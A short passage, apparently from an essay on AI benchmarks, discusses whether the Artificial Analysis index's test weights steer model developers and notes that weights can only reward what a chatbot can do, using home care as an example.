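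Changes to an index's weights would provide better evidence. Artificial Analysis has added and dropped tests several times. If its index steers developers, scores on a newly added test should start rising faster than scores on similar tests it never included. Artificial Analysis may add tests on which it already expects rapid progress, so the comparison would need to account for that.

Weights can also steer developers only toward what a test can measure. A heavy weight on home care would reward a developer for better care plans and visit notes, because a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as helping clients get dressed. Aides might welcome less paperwork, but paperwork is a small part of the job on which home care's weight is based.
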